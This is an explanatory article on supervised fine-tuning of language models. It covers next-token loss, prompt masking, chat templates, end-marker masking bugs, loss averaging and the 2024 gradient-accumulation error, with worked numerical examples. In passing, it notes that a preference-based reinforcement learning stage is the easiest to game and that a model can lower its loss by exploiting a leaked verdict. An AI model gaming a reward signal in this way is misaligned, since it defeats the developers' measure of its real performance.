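# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations with the prompt left out of the loss

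## Language models, prompts and demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. A developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to predict each answer piece by piece, given the request. Usually, only errors on the answer count toward the loss. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI presented in January 2022. In recipes from 2026, developers still run SFT directly after pretraining, though on very different data.

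### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. Common words usually take one token and rare words several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that every probability is positive and they add up to 1.

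*Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), works through an example of this for the opening "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words. The scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real model does the same over tens of thousands of tokens or more.

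To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If it picks "all", the next probabilities are for the token after "So long and thanks for all", where "the" has a probability of 0.77 in the textbook's example. The program stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. Because the tokens are picked at random, the same opening can lead to different texts on different runs.

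The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which are set by training. At each position in a real text, the training program checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the next token is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82; at 0.60 it would be 0.51, and at 1 it would be zero. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. In each step, the program calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew slightly, then adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the loss. One step on one sentence changes the model very little. Pretraining repeats the step over trillions of tokens from websites, books and code, and nobody has to label them because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text.

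### Why a base model may continue a question

A base model is a language model after pretraining on general text and before any fine-tuning. Its probabilities reflect what tends to come next in documents like the ones it trained on. An answer often follows a question in such documents, but many continue differently. A worksheet, for example, may follow one question with another. The *LLM literacy series*, teaching material from the University of New Mexico, gives the example of a list of quiz questions, which a base model continues with more quiz questions.

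Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, give an example from early work with GPT models. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", the model continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable guess at the next line of a document, but it is useless as an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that the company trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of Internet text, not to do what the user wants.

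This is only a tendency. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), includes an example in which GPT-3 responded to a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code with four multiple-choice options and no answer. They chose the prompt to illustrate this failure, and they report that GPT-3 answers the same question about half of the time. A user can also make an answer more likely by making the prompt look like a document in which an answer must follow, for instance by writing "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it.

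Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prefix. Two of them spent an hour each looking for the best text to put before a user's request, and they used the winning prefix in their comparisons. Their labelers, the contractors who judged the outputs, preferred GPT-3 with a prefix to GPT-3 without one, and preferred the model fine-tuned on demonstrations to both. So the base model could already do much of what users asked when given a good prefix, and fine-tuning removes the need for one.

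### Prompt, demonstration, policy and KL divergence

A prompt is everything the model is given before it starts to answer, including the user's latest message, any earlier turns of the conversation, and any system text from the developer, such as an instruction to be concise. If a user asks for the capital of France, then asks "And of Spain?", the prompt for the second answer contains both questions and the first answer.

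A demonstration is the answer that the model learns to reproduce for a prompt. For the moon-landing prompt, it might be three plain sentences about astronauts who flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked around and came home. Jurafsky and Martin use the word differently, for worked examples placed inside a prompt to show the model what kind of task to do. Here it always means the answer in a training pair.

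In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Given the prompt "Is a tomato a fruit? Answer yes or no.", one policy might assign 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In the textbook example above, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

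KL divergence measures how far one policy is from another. It is the average extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. For data from a distribution P and predictions from Q, summing over the possible answers y:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose that P is the tomato policy with 0.9 on "yes", and Q is a policy that puts 0.5 on each answer. Predicting P's answers with Q gives an average loss of 0.69, while predicting them with P itself gives 0.33. The difference, about 0.37, is the KL divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it depends on which policy produces the data and which predicts it. With data from Q and predictions from P, the divergence is 0.51, because P gives only 0.1 to an answer that Q produces half the time.

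Reinforcement learning, which usually follows SFT, trains the model on its own answers. The training program gives the policy a prompt and samples one or more answers. A scorer outside the policy then rates each answer. It can be a network trained on human judgements or a check such as whether a program passes its tests. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the process with new answers from the updated policy. If the tomato policy earns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", its probability of "yes" rises from 0.9 towards 1. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning doesn't need a good answer supplied in advance, only a way to recognise one and a policy that sometimes produces one. Developers often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence from the starting model, which limits how far the policy moves from that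 model.

### Where demonstrations come from

The direct way to get demonstrations is to pay people to write them. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to work out what the user wanted, skip requests that were too unclear, and consider truthfulness and harmful content.

The contractors also wrote most of the prompts. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 because it handled them badly, so the researchers had no stock of real instructions to start from. Of the 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 came from the contractors and 1,430 from customers who had tried an early version of InstructGPT. Some contractors wrote one instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers turned into several training prompts by choosing different examples to show,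 so the dataset contains fewer separate ideas than prompts.

Volunteers can write demonstrations on a larger scale. In the Aya project, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 pairs of prompts and demonstrations. But writing is slow and expensive, so developers looked early on for answers people had already written for other purposes. Thousands of older research datasets contain questions with correct answers, or texts with summaries, and a simple template turns each entry into a prompt and a demonstration. This yields millions of pairs at almost no cost.

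Such pairs may not teach a model what users want. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two collections of this kind, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both models did slightly worse than one trained on contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The researchers attribute this to the older datasets favouring tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test used the kind of prompts InstructGPT was built for, so it does not show that 13,000 good demonstrations beat a million mediocre ones everywhere. It does suggest that a large dataset is of limited use when its tasks differ from what users ask for.

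Today a language model often writes the demonstrations. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker one on its responses. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) names GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as examples of such teachers. People may still check the results. Jurafsky and Martin describe a safety dataset for which a language model paraphrased harmful questions and wrote safe answers, which researchers then reviewed by hand. Mixing as few as 500 of these examples into a large dataset made the resulting models substantially less harmful.

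A developer can also create demonstrations without a stronger model, by sampling and filtering. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, a program or a person throws out the bad ones, and the rest become demonstrations for the next round of training. This works best when attempts are easy to check, as with mathematics problems that have a known answer. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this method, in which the developers of Solar Open, an open model, ran some preliminary reinforcement learning and added the successful attempts to their SFT data.

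*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how SFT data have changed since InstructGPT. It describes how a team at Amazon trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters (another word for weights). The team used 9.01 million SFT examples, roughly 700 times as many as for InstructGPT. All of them came from 17 public datasets, and the team commissioned no new human writing. Several of those datasets contain answers generated by other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

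The content has changed too. Almost 46% of the examples show a model working as an agent, for instance calling tools or editing code over many turns, and less than 18% are general chat. Borrowed data also need a check that data from OpenAI's contractors did not, because public datasets can contain questions later used to test the model. Chang and colleagues searched for overlaps and removed 4,187 examples.

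Nine million is high, but datasets in the millions are now common. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which repeats the SFT stage of the open Olmo 3 models, reports 2.1 million examples for that stage. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) reports about 3.16 million for a model of only 0.3 billion parameters, meant to run on a phone or similar device. A chapter on instruction tuning in a book published by Manning gives a rule of thumb that about a million well-chosen prompts provide an excellent base for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with diminishing returns after that. Some developers evidently think the extra millions are worth having, at least when the data are free and must cover code, tools and long chains of reasoning as well as chat.

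### The order of the stages

InstructGPT established a three-stage order that later work still refers to. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations to produce the SFT model. Labelers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, most of them sampled from SFT models, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that assigns a single score to a prompt and an answer. Finally, they trained the SFT model further by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score and a KL penalty for departing from the SFT model. For the largest model, the SFT stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 60 for reinforcement learning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

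Developers have since varied what follows SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows SFT with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. Chang and colleagues run seven reinforcement learning stages after SFT, and put the one that relies on preference judgements last because it is the easiest to game.

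## From one pair to a training loss

Contractors, volunteers and stronger models all supply a prompt and a demonstration as two pieces of text. Gradient descent works by lowering a single number, the loss. To compute it, the training program joins the two texts into one sequence, runs the model on it, measures how badly the model predicted each token, and adds up the errors on the demonstration. The prompt "Who wrote Hamlet?" and the demonstration "Shakespeare." are enough to illustrate these steps.

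### Wrapping the pair in a chat template

A chat model, like a base model, continues a sequence of tokens. A conversation therefore has to become one sequence before a model can train on it, and that sequence has to show who wrote each message. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes the usual solution, a chat template, which puts a fixed pattern of markers around the messages. Typically, one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the model's turn, and an end marker closes a message.

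In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues put a dozen instruction datasets into one format of this kind, with a role marker before every message and an end marker after every answer. When the finished model serves a user, the surrounding program writes the marker that opens the model's turn, lets the model continue from there, and stops when the model produces the end marker. Hugging Face warns that without the opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

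The choice of markers is arbitrary, but a model has to be used with the same markers it was trained on. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Mistral's template puts the user's message between a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr's labels each speaker. Hugging Face says such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A smaller mistake is to let the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) add start and end tokens when the template has already added them.

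The tokeniser then converts the text into a list of numbers, each giving a token's position in the vocabulary. Some programs tokenise the prompt and the demonstration separately and then join the two lists. The trainer described in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* joins the texts first. When the texts are joined first, the tokeniser may merge the last character of the prompt and the first character of the demonstration into one token that spans both. A special marker between the two texts prevents this.

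Finally, the program records a loss mask, a 0 or 1 for each token. Wang and colleagues gave a 1 to every token between the marker that opens the model's turn and the next user marker, including the end marker. The opening marker gets a 0 because the surrounding program always writes it, so the model never has to produce it.

### One forward pass

If we leave out the role markers and suppose that each word is one token, the example has eight tokens: a start token, "Who", "wrote", "Hamlet", the question mark, "Shakespeare", the full stop and the end marker. In a forward pass, the network takes in the whole sequence and calculates next-token probabilities at every position. At "Who" it predicts the second word of the question, and at the question mark it predicts the first token of the answer. The program discards the eighth prediction, made at the end marker, because there is no next token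 to compare it with.

During training, the model always reads the demonstration's earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose that after the question mark it gives "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.50 and "William" 0.30. If it were answering a user, it might well pick "William" and continue from there. In training, the next position contains "Shakespeare" because the demonstration does, and the model predicts the token after that. This is called teacher forcing, which *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, credits to Williams and Zipser (1989).

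Teacher forcing makes training fast. Since every token is known in advance, the program can calculate all the predictions in one pass, whereas generating text takes a new pass for each token. The single pass works only if no position has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict, so the attention mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that teacher forcing and the mask together let an analysis written for a single prediction cover an answer of many tokens.

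The program compares the model's predictions with the labels, which are a second copy of the token list. The prediction at each position is for the next token, so the program shifts the labels one place to match. *LossInspector* (2025), a developer's walkthrough of one training library, prints the function in Hugging Face's code that does this by adding a filler label at the end and dropping the first label. If a developer has already shifted the labels by hand, the library shifts them again, and the model learns to predict the token after next.

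In common libraries, a masked token has the label −100. The number is arbitrary, but no real token can have it because vocabulary numbers start at zero. The convention comes from the neural network library PyTorch, where −100 is the default for labels to ignore. In PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, an ignored label contributes nothing to the gradient and doesn't count in the denominator when the loss is averaged. For the Hamlet pair, the labels before the shift are five labels of −100, followed by the vocabulary numbers of "Shakespeare", the full stop and the end marker.

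After the shift, the label "Shakespeare" is at the position of the question mark. The mask applies to the token being predicted, and the model predicts the first answer token at the last position of the prompt. Code that masks every prediction made at a prompt position would therefore drop the first token of every answer from the loss, which is the most important token when the answer is one word.

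### The formula and where it comes from

Call the tokens of the joined sequence $z_1$ to $z_T$, with the start token as $z_1$, and let $m_t$ be the loss mask for token $t$. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} m_t \,\log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})}{\sum_{t=2}^{T} m_t}$$

The sum starts at 2 because nothing precedes the start token. Each term is the loss on one token. The mask deletes the terms for the prompt, and the denominator counts the terms that remain. If the mask contains no 1s, the formula divides zero by zero. This can happen when truncating a long example to a maximum length removes the whole demonstration.

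The formula follows from a simple aim, which is to find the weights under which the demonstration is as probable as possible, given the prompt. In statistics this is maximum likelihood. Write the prompt as $x$ and the demonstration as $y$, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$. The probability of $y$ is then a product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

For a long answer this product is tiny, and it is awkward to differentiate. Its logarithm is largest for the same weights and turns the product into a sum. Putting a minus sign in front gives a quantity to minimise:

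$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

*SRFT* (2025), a paper on combining SFT with reinforcement learning, follows the same steps. The right-hand side is the numerator of $L$ with its minus sign, because the mask selects exactly the demonstration tokens, and the prompt comes before each of them. Dividing by the number of demonstration tokens turns the sum into an average per token. This doesn't change which weights are best for a single pair, but when a program averages over several pairs, it affects how much pairs of different lengths count relative to each other.

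Setting every $m_t$ to 1 makes the numerator $-\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$, the negative log-probability of the prompt and the demonstration together. Minimizing this trains the model to write users' questions as well as answer them.

Apart from the mask, nothing here is special to SFT. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the SFT loss as the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, with the question given. Cross-entropy in general compares a target distribution $Q$ over the vocabulary with the model's distribution $p$:

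$$H(Q, p) = -\sum_{k} Q_k \log p_k$$

In SFT, the target is "one-hot", meaning it puts probability 1 on the token in the demonstration and 0 on all others. All terms of the cross-entropy except the one for that token are therefore zero, so the loss is the token's negative log-probability.

### The seven predictions worked out

Suppose the model gives the seven tokens after the start token the following probabilities. Losses are natural logarithms, rounded to two places.

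| Token to predict | Probability | Loss | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
| wrote | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Hamlet | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 |
| ? | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Shakespeare | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 |

The losses on the three demonstration tokens sum to 1.02, and their mean is about 0.34. The derivation gives the same total from the probability of the whole demonstration, which is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36. The negative logarithm of 0.36 is 1.02.

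Without the mask, the sum over all seven tokens is 11.15 and the mean is about 1.59. The prompt accounts for 10.13 of the sum, or 91%. Most of that comes from facts that no model could predict, such as which play the user would ask about.

The same improvement also lowers the masked average more than the unmasked one. If training raises the probability of "Shakespeare" from 0.50 to 0.90 and leaves the probabilities of the other tokens in the pair unchanged, the masked loss drops from 0.34 to 0.14. The unmasked loss drops from 1.59 to 1.51, which a developer could easily miss on a noisy loss curve.

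### What the gradient does to the scores

The loss by itself doesn't show how the model changes. For that one needs the gradient, and at the output layer it has a very simple form. Let $s_k$ be the score of token $k$ before the softmax (researchers call these scores logits), and let $y$ be the correct token. Then

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} = -s_y + \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) differentiates the two terms in turn. The first, $-s_y$, contributes −1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The derivative of the second with respect to $s_k$ is $e^{s_k}$ divided by the sum, which is the softmax probability $p_k$. Together:

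$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. At the question mark, where the model gives "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.50 and "William" 0.30, the gradient is −0.50 for "Shakespeare" and +0.30 for "William". Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of "Shakespeare" and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The gradient's entries always sum to zero.

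If the program could change the scores directly, with a step of size 1, the score for "Shakespeare" would rise by 0.50 and the score for "William" would fall by 0.30. If the remaining 0.20 of probability is spread thinly over many tokens, the softmax would then give "Shakespeare" a probability of about 0.66. The program actually changes the weights, which affect every prediction at once, and it takes much smaller steps.

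The lower the probability the model gave the correct token, the larger the gradient on that token's score. The end marker already has a probability of 0.90, so the gradient on its score has a size of only 0.10. The masked mean multiplies each token's gradient by $m_t$ and divides by the number of unmasked tokens, here 3. "Hamlet" has a probability of 0.02, so its gradient would have a size of 0.98 before averaging, the largest in the sequence, but the mask sets it to zero.

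*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) rearranges the formula to find the target implied by any loss. If the loss produces gradient $g_k$, the implied target is $p_k - g_k$. A masked token has zero gradient, so its implied target equals the model's current prediction. Full masking therefore does not train the model to change how it continues "Who wrote", although that may still drift as the weights change for other reasons.

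The same formula applies when people answer differently. If seven out of ten demonstrations for the Hamlet prompt begin with "Shakespeare" and three with "William", the average one-hot target is 0.7 for "Shakespeare" and 0.3 for "William". The average gradient is zero when the model's probabilities match those shares. The loss therefore pulls the model towards the mixture of answers in the data, regardless of which answer is better.

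### Two masks with different jobs

In code, the loss mask and the attention mask often look alike, as lists of zeros and ones of the same length, but they act at different points. The attention mask is used inside the network, which keeps a list of numbers, called the internal state, at every position and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, the attention step brings information into a position from the states of other positions, and the attention mask controls which ones. The loss mask is applied after the network has made its predictions and controls only which errors count toward the loss.

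Confusing the loss mask with the attention mask would ruin the training. If a program hid the prompt with the attention mask, the model would have to predict "Shakespeare" from the start token alone. It would learn which answers are common in the dataset but not how they depend on the question. With the loss mask, the model still uses all of "Who wrote Hamlet?" to predict the answer, but the loss excludes its predictions of the question's tokens.

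Developers can keep any text in the model's context and leave it out of the loss, including parts of the answer, because the two choices are independent. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), each training sequence contains a problem, a stretch of unfinished reasoning, and a lead-in that asks for the model's confidence in its answer so far. The loss covers only the tokens of the confidence figure, such as "72%". The whole sequence can be up to 16,384 tokens long for most of the models in that work.

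Some demonstrations in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contain a wrong first answer, then a critique, then a revision. The wrong answer has mask 0 and the rest counts toward the loss, so the model learns to criticise and repair the error without being directly trained to write it. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) masks all of a wrong answer except a closing tag that marks it as unverified.

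*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) covers an even cleaner case, because the input is identical with and without the mask. The training program inserts pause tokens, which are fillers with no meaning, into the demonstration. If the mask removes the loss on these tokens, the model learns to predict the normal answer from text that may contain pauses, but it isn't directly trained to produce them. If the loss on them counts, the model also learns to produce them.

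### Gradient at the prompt positions

Masked tokens still affect what the model learns. The model predicts "Shakespeare" at the question mark's position, using attention to draw on the internal state at "Hamlet". When the program works backwards from the loss on "Shakespeare" to compute how each quantity in the network affected it, it reaches that state and then the weights that produced it.

A toy network with two weights makes this visible. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The score of "Shakespeare" exceeds the score of its rival by $a \cdot h$, where $h$ is the internal state at "Hamlet", a single number. That state is $h = b \cdot x$, where $x$ stands for the input token. The weight $b$ processes the prompt and the weight $a$ reads the result. Let $a = 2$, $x = 1$ and $b = 0$. The state is then 0, the two answers tie, and "Shakespeare" has probability 0.5. The output gradient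 is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = (p - 1)\, a\, x = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = (p - 1)\, h = 0$$

In this step, only the weight that processes the prompt changes, even though the prompt tokens have no loss. A real network is far larger and uses the same weights at every position, so every pair trains the weights that process prompts. The mask removes the loss for predicting prompt tokens, such as "Hamlet" after "Who wrote".

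The last layer's final state at "Who" is used only to predict "wrote", which the loss leaves out, so there is no need to compute scores for that prediction. By default, Hugging Face's trainer therefore skips converting states into scores wherever the label is −100, which saves memory. Every earlier step still has to run for the prompt tokens because the answer depends on those steps.

The indirect gradient is probably weaker than the direct one. *TokenSeek* (2026), which looks for tokens that a program can skip to save memory in fine-tuning, maps gradients over six example sequences of 126 to 1,067 tokens. The gradients are larger towards the response than earlier in the sequence, but six examples are too few to show how general this pattern is.

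Changing the unscored text can affect how well the trained model performs. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, using a larger model's written reasoning as training material. In two versions, only the final verdict token had a loss. One version kept all the reasoning in the answer and masked it. The other moved the first half of the reasoning into the prompt, after deleting sentences that revealed the verdict, and masked the second half. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult searches, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.3 with the first version and 34.2 with the second. Standard training, which also put a loss on the reasoning, gave 31.5.

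So two versions with a loss on the same token ended up almost four points apart because the text without a loss was different. The researchers tested this on only one model size. They also warn that the masked second half of the reasoning could still state the verdict, and a model can lower its loss by finding the verdict there instead of working it out. A low loss is then weak evidence of how well the model will do in use, when that text is gone.

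### Why the end marker counts

The last token of the demonstration is an end marker. It carries no content for the user, but it is included in the loss because the model has to learn to predict it like any other token. If the model doesn't produce the marker, generation runs on to the length limit. In the Hamlet example, the model gives the marker a probability of 0.90 after the full stop, so it would stop there nine times out of ten.

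If the end marker has mask 0, the output gradient can only lower its score. At the positions that predict "Shakespeare" and the full stop, the marker is one of the wrong tokens, so training pushes its score down a little. Training would push the score up only at the position that predicts the marker, which now has no loss. Over thousands of pairs, the model is never directly trained to stop, so it answers correctly and then carries on, perhaps with a second answer or a new question, until it reaches the limit.

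This common accident usually starts with padding. To process several sequences together, a program fills the shorter ones up to equal length with a padding token, which it masks. Some models have no padding token, so developers reuse the end marker. Code that masks every padding token then masks the real end marker too. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user describes a model that always ran to the maximum length for this reason. The training loss fell steadily, but it couldn't reveal the fault because it excluded the one token the model was failing to learn. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids this by padding with a reserved or "unknown" token and keeping the loss on the end marker.

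In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe further pretraining at Baidu in which the training code masked the loss on the end marker. The model improved on nearly every benchmark, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. The new data appeared to have harmed the model's reasoning until the researchers read the outputs and found that it often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. After they restored the loss on the end marker, without changing the data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training. This was continued pretraining, not SFT, but the loss and the fault are the same.

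The end marker must also match the model's end token. In some base models, including Qwen's, the chat template's end-of-turn marker differs from that token, and according to Hugging Face's documentation, answers won't terminate correctly unless developers align the two. Some templates also close the user's message with the same marker, so a program has to decide by position which end markers count toward the loss. The one after "Who wrote Hamlet?" doesn't count, because it belongs to the prompt.

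With the end marker in the loss, the model learns when to stop from where the demonstrations stop. It can still stop too early or too late, and *The Devil is in the EOS* cites findings of both errors. In machine translation, Kulikov and colleagues (2021) found that treating the end marker like any other token led models to favour short outputs and stop too early. Yue and colleagues (2024) found that image-description models trained on long captions often went on after they had covered everything in the picture.

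*Structured Reasoning* uses this to train the model to stop after a correct answer and continue after a wrong one. When the critique confirms that the first answer was right, the training sequence has a one-token end marker directly after the critique. When the critique finds an error, the revision follows directly, with no end marker in between.

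## Averaging the loss over conversations and batches

The three counted tokens in the Hamlet pair (those with mask 1) have a mean loss of 0.34. A training step covers a whole batch of pairs, for example 128 in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), and their demonstrations can differ widely in length. The program must combine the batch's token losses into one number, and the denominator it uses determines how much each demonstration affects the weights.

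### Mean over tokens or mean over examples

Suppose a batch holds two demonstrations, one of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and one of 990 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5. Their token losses sum to 20 and 495. The token mean divides the total by the number of counted tokens, which gives 515/1,000 = 0.515. The example mean averages the two demonstrations' mean losses, which gives (2.0 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25.

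In general, for $N$ demonstrations, let $S_i$ be the summed loss of demonstration $i$ and $n_i$ its number of counted tokens. Then

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

The two formulas use the same token losses but weight them very differently:

| | Short demonstration | Long demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Counted tokens | 10 | 990 |
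| Weight of one token, token mean | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Weight of one token, example mean | 1/20 | 1/1,980 |
| Weight of the whole demonstration, token mean | 1% | 99% |
| Weight of the whole demonstration, example mean | 50% | 50% |

With the token mean, a dataset that mixes one-line facts with long worked solutions trains the model mostly on the solutions. With the example mean, each one-line fact counts as much as each solution, so each of its tokens weighs 99 times as much as a token in a long solution. This includes the end marker, so the example mean trains the model much more strongly to stop after a short answer than after a long one.

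The example mean can also make the model more likely to give short answers. Suppose the two demonstrations answer the same prompt and differ from their first token onwards. As with "Shakespeare" and "William", the average gradient on that first token is zero when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data, but here the shares are weighted. The token mean gives the two first tokens equal weight, so each gets a probability of 0.5. The example mean weights them 1/20 and 1/1,980, so the short answer's first token gets 0.99. Most datasets have only one demonstration per prompt, so the effect usually has to come from similar prompts and is probably much weaker.

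Reinforcement learning involves the same choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to that stage, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that averages the loss, and one of the runs drifts towards concise answers. This result doesn't carry over directly to SFT, because reinforcement learning makes some answers less likely, while SFT makes every demonstration more likely.

Developers use both averages, sometimes for the same model. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports training runs with each. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an SFT stage that uses the token mean, followed by a second stage that averages within each conversation first to reduce the dominance of long outputs. The second stage also adds conversations of up to 512,000 tokens. With the token mean, a conversation of that length would outweigh 500 answers of 500 tokens each combined,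 even if only half of its tokens counted towards the loss.

Training can also account for length through the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Both averages discard the total number of counted tokens, so a batch with 100 of them may move the weights about as far as a batch with 100,000, even though the smaller batch gives a much noisier estimate of the gradient. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) adjust the learning rate according to context length when training their Polish model. They also weight each training example's loss by the example's quality.

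### The gradient-accumulation error of October 2024

A large batch often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into micro-batches, computes the gradient for each one, adds the gradients up, and updates the weights only after the last micro-batch. Four micro-batches of 8 examples should produce the same step as one batch of 32.

Widely used libraries computed a separate token mean for each micro-batch and then averaged those means. If the short and long demonstrations above are in separate micro-batches, the short one gives 2.0 and the long one gives 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which is the example mean rather than the token mean of 0.515 that the developer asked for.

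With larger micro-batches, the result depends on how the examples are shuffled, even when the data and the model stay the same. Two copies of the short demonstration and two of the long one can be split into micro-batches of two in different ways. If each micro-batch has one short and one long demonstration, both means are 0.515, and so is their average. If the two short ones are together, the means are 2.0 and 0.5, and the average is 1.25.

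Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, made the problem widely known in *Bugs in LLM Training* on 15 October 2024. They credit a discovery in 2021 and Benjamin Marie's rediscovery the week before. They kept the total batch at 16 examples and varied the number of micro-batches. The more micro-batches they used, the further the trained weights ended up from those of a full-batch run. When they removed the denominator altogether, the loss curves matched, so rounding errors were not the main cause.

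They also give a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but it assumes that the summed losses are equal, which is not true in general. If the 10-token demonstration had a mean loss of 0.5 and the 990-token one 2.0, the correct token mean would be 1.985 and the faulty average would still be 1.25.

The maintainers of Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, published their own account, *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), a day later. It gives the correct loss as the total loss across all the micro-batches of a step, divided by the number of tokens that count toward the loss. The fix changes two lines so that the loss function adds up the token losses instead of averaging them, then divides by a count that the training loop supplies. In the example, the short demonstration contributes 20/1,000 and the long one 495/1,000, so the loss is 0.515 however the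 program splits the batch.

To supply that count, the training loop has to load all the micro-batches of a step before it processes the first. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, muellerzr (2024), a member of the Transformers team, reproduced the error with a small model and a batch of eight. After the fix, the losses with and without accumulation agreed to about five decimal places. He notes that the same error arises when several GPUs share a batch, because each GPU has only its own token count. The GPUs then have to exchange their counts, which takes extra time. In his test on eight GPUs, the results without the exchange were already much closer than before the fix, so he leaves developers to decide whether the exchange is worth the extra time.

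The error may have lasted so long because it does little harm in pretraining, where much of this code originated. Pretraining programs fill every sequence to the same length and count every token, so all micro-batches have equal token counts and the average of their means is correct. In SFT the counts almost always differ. Limozin, Durech and colleagues make this point in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026) and report that the libraries OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had the error.

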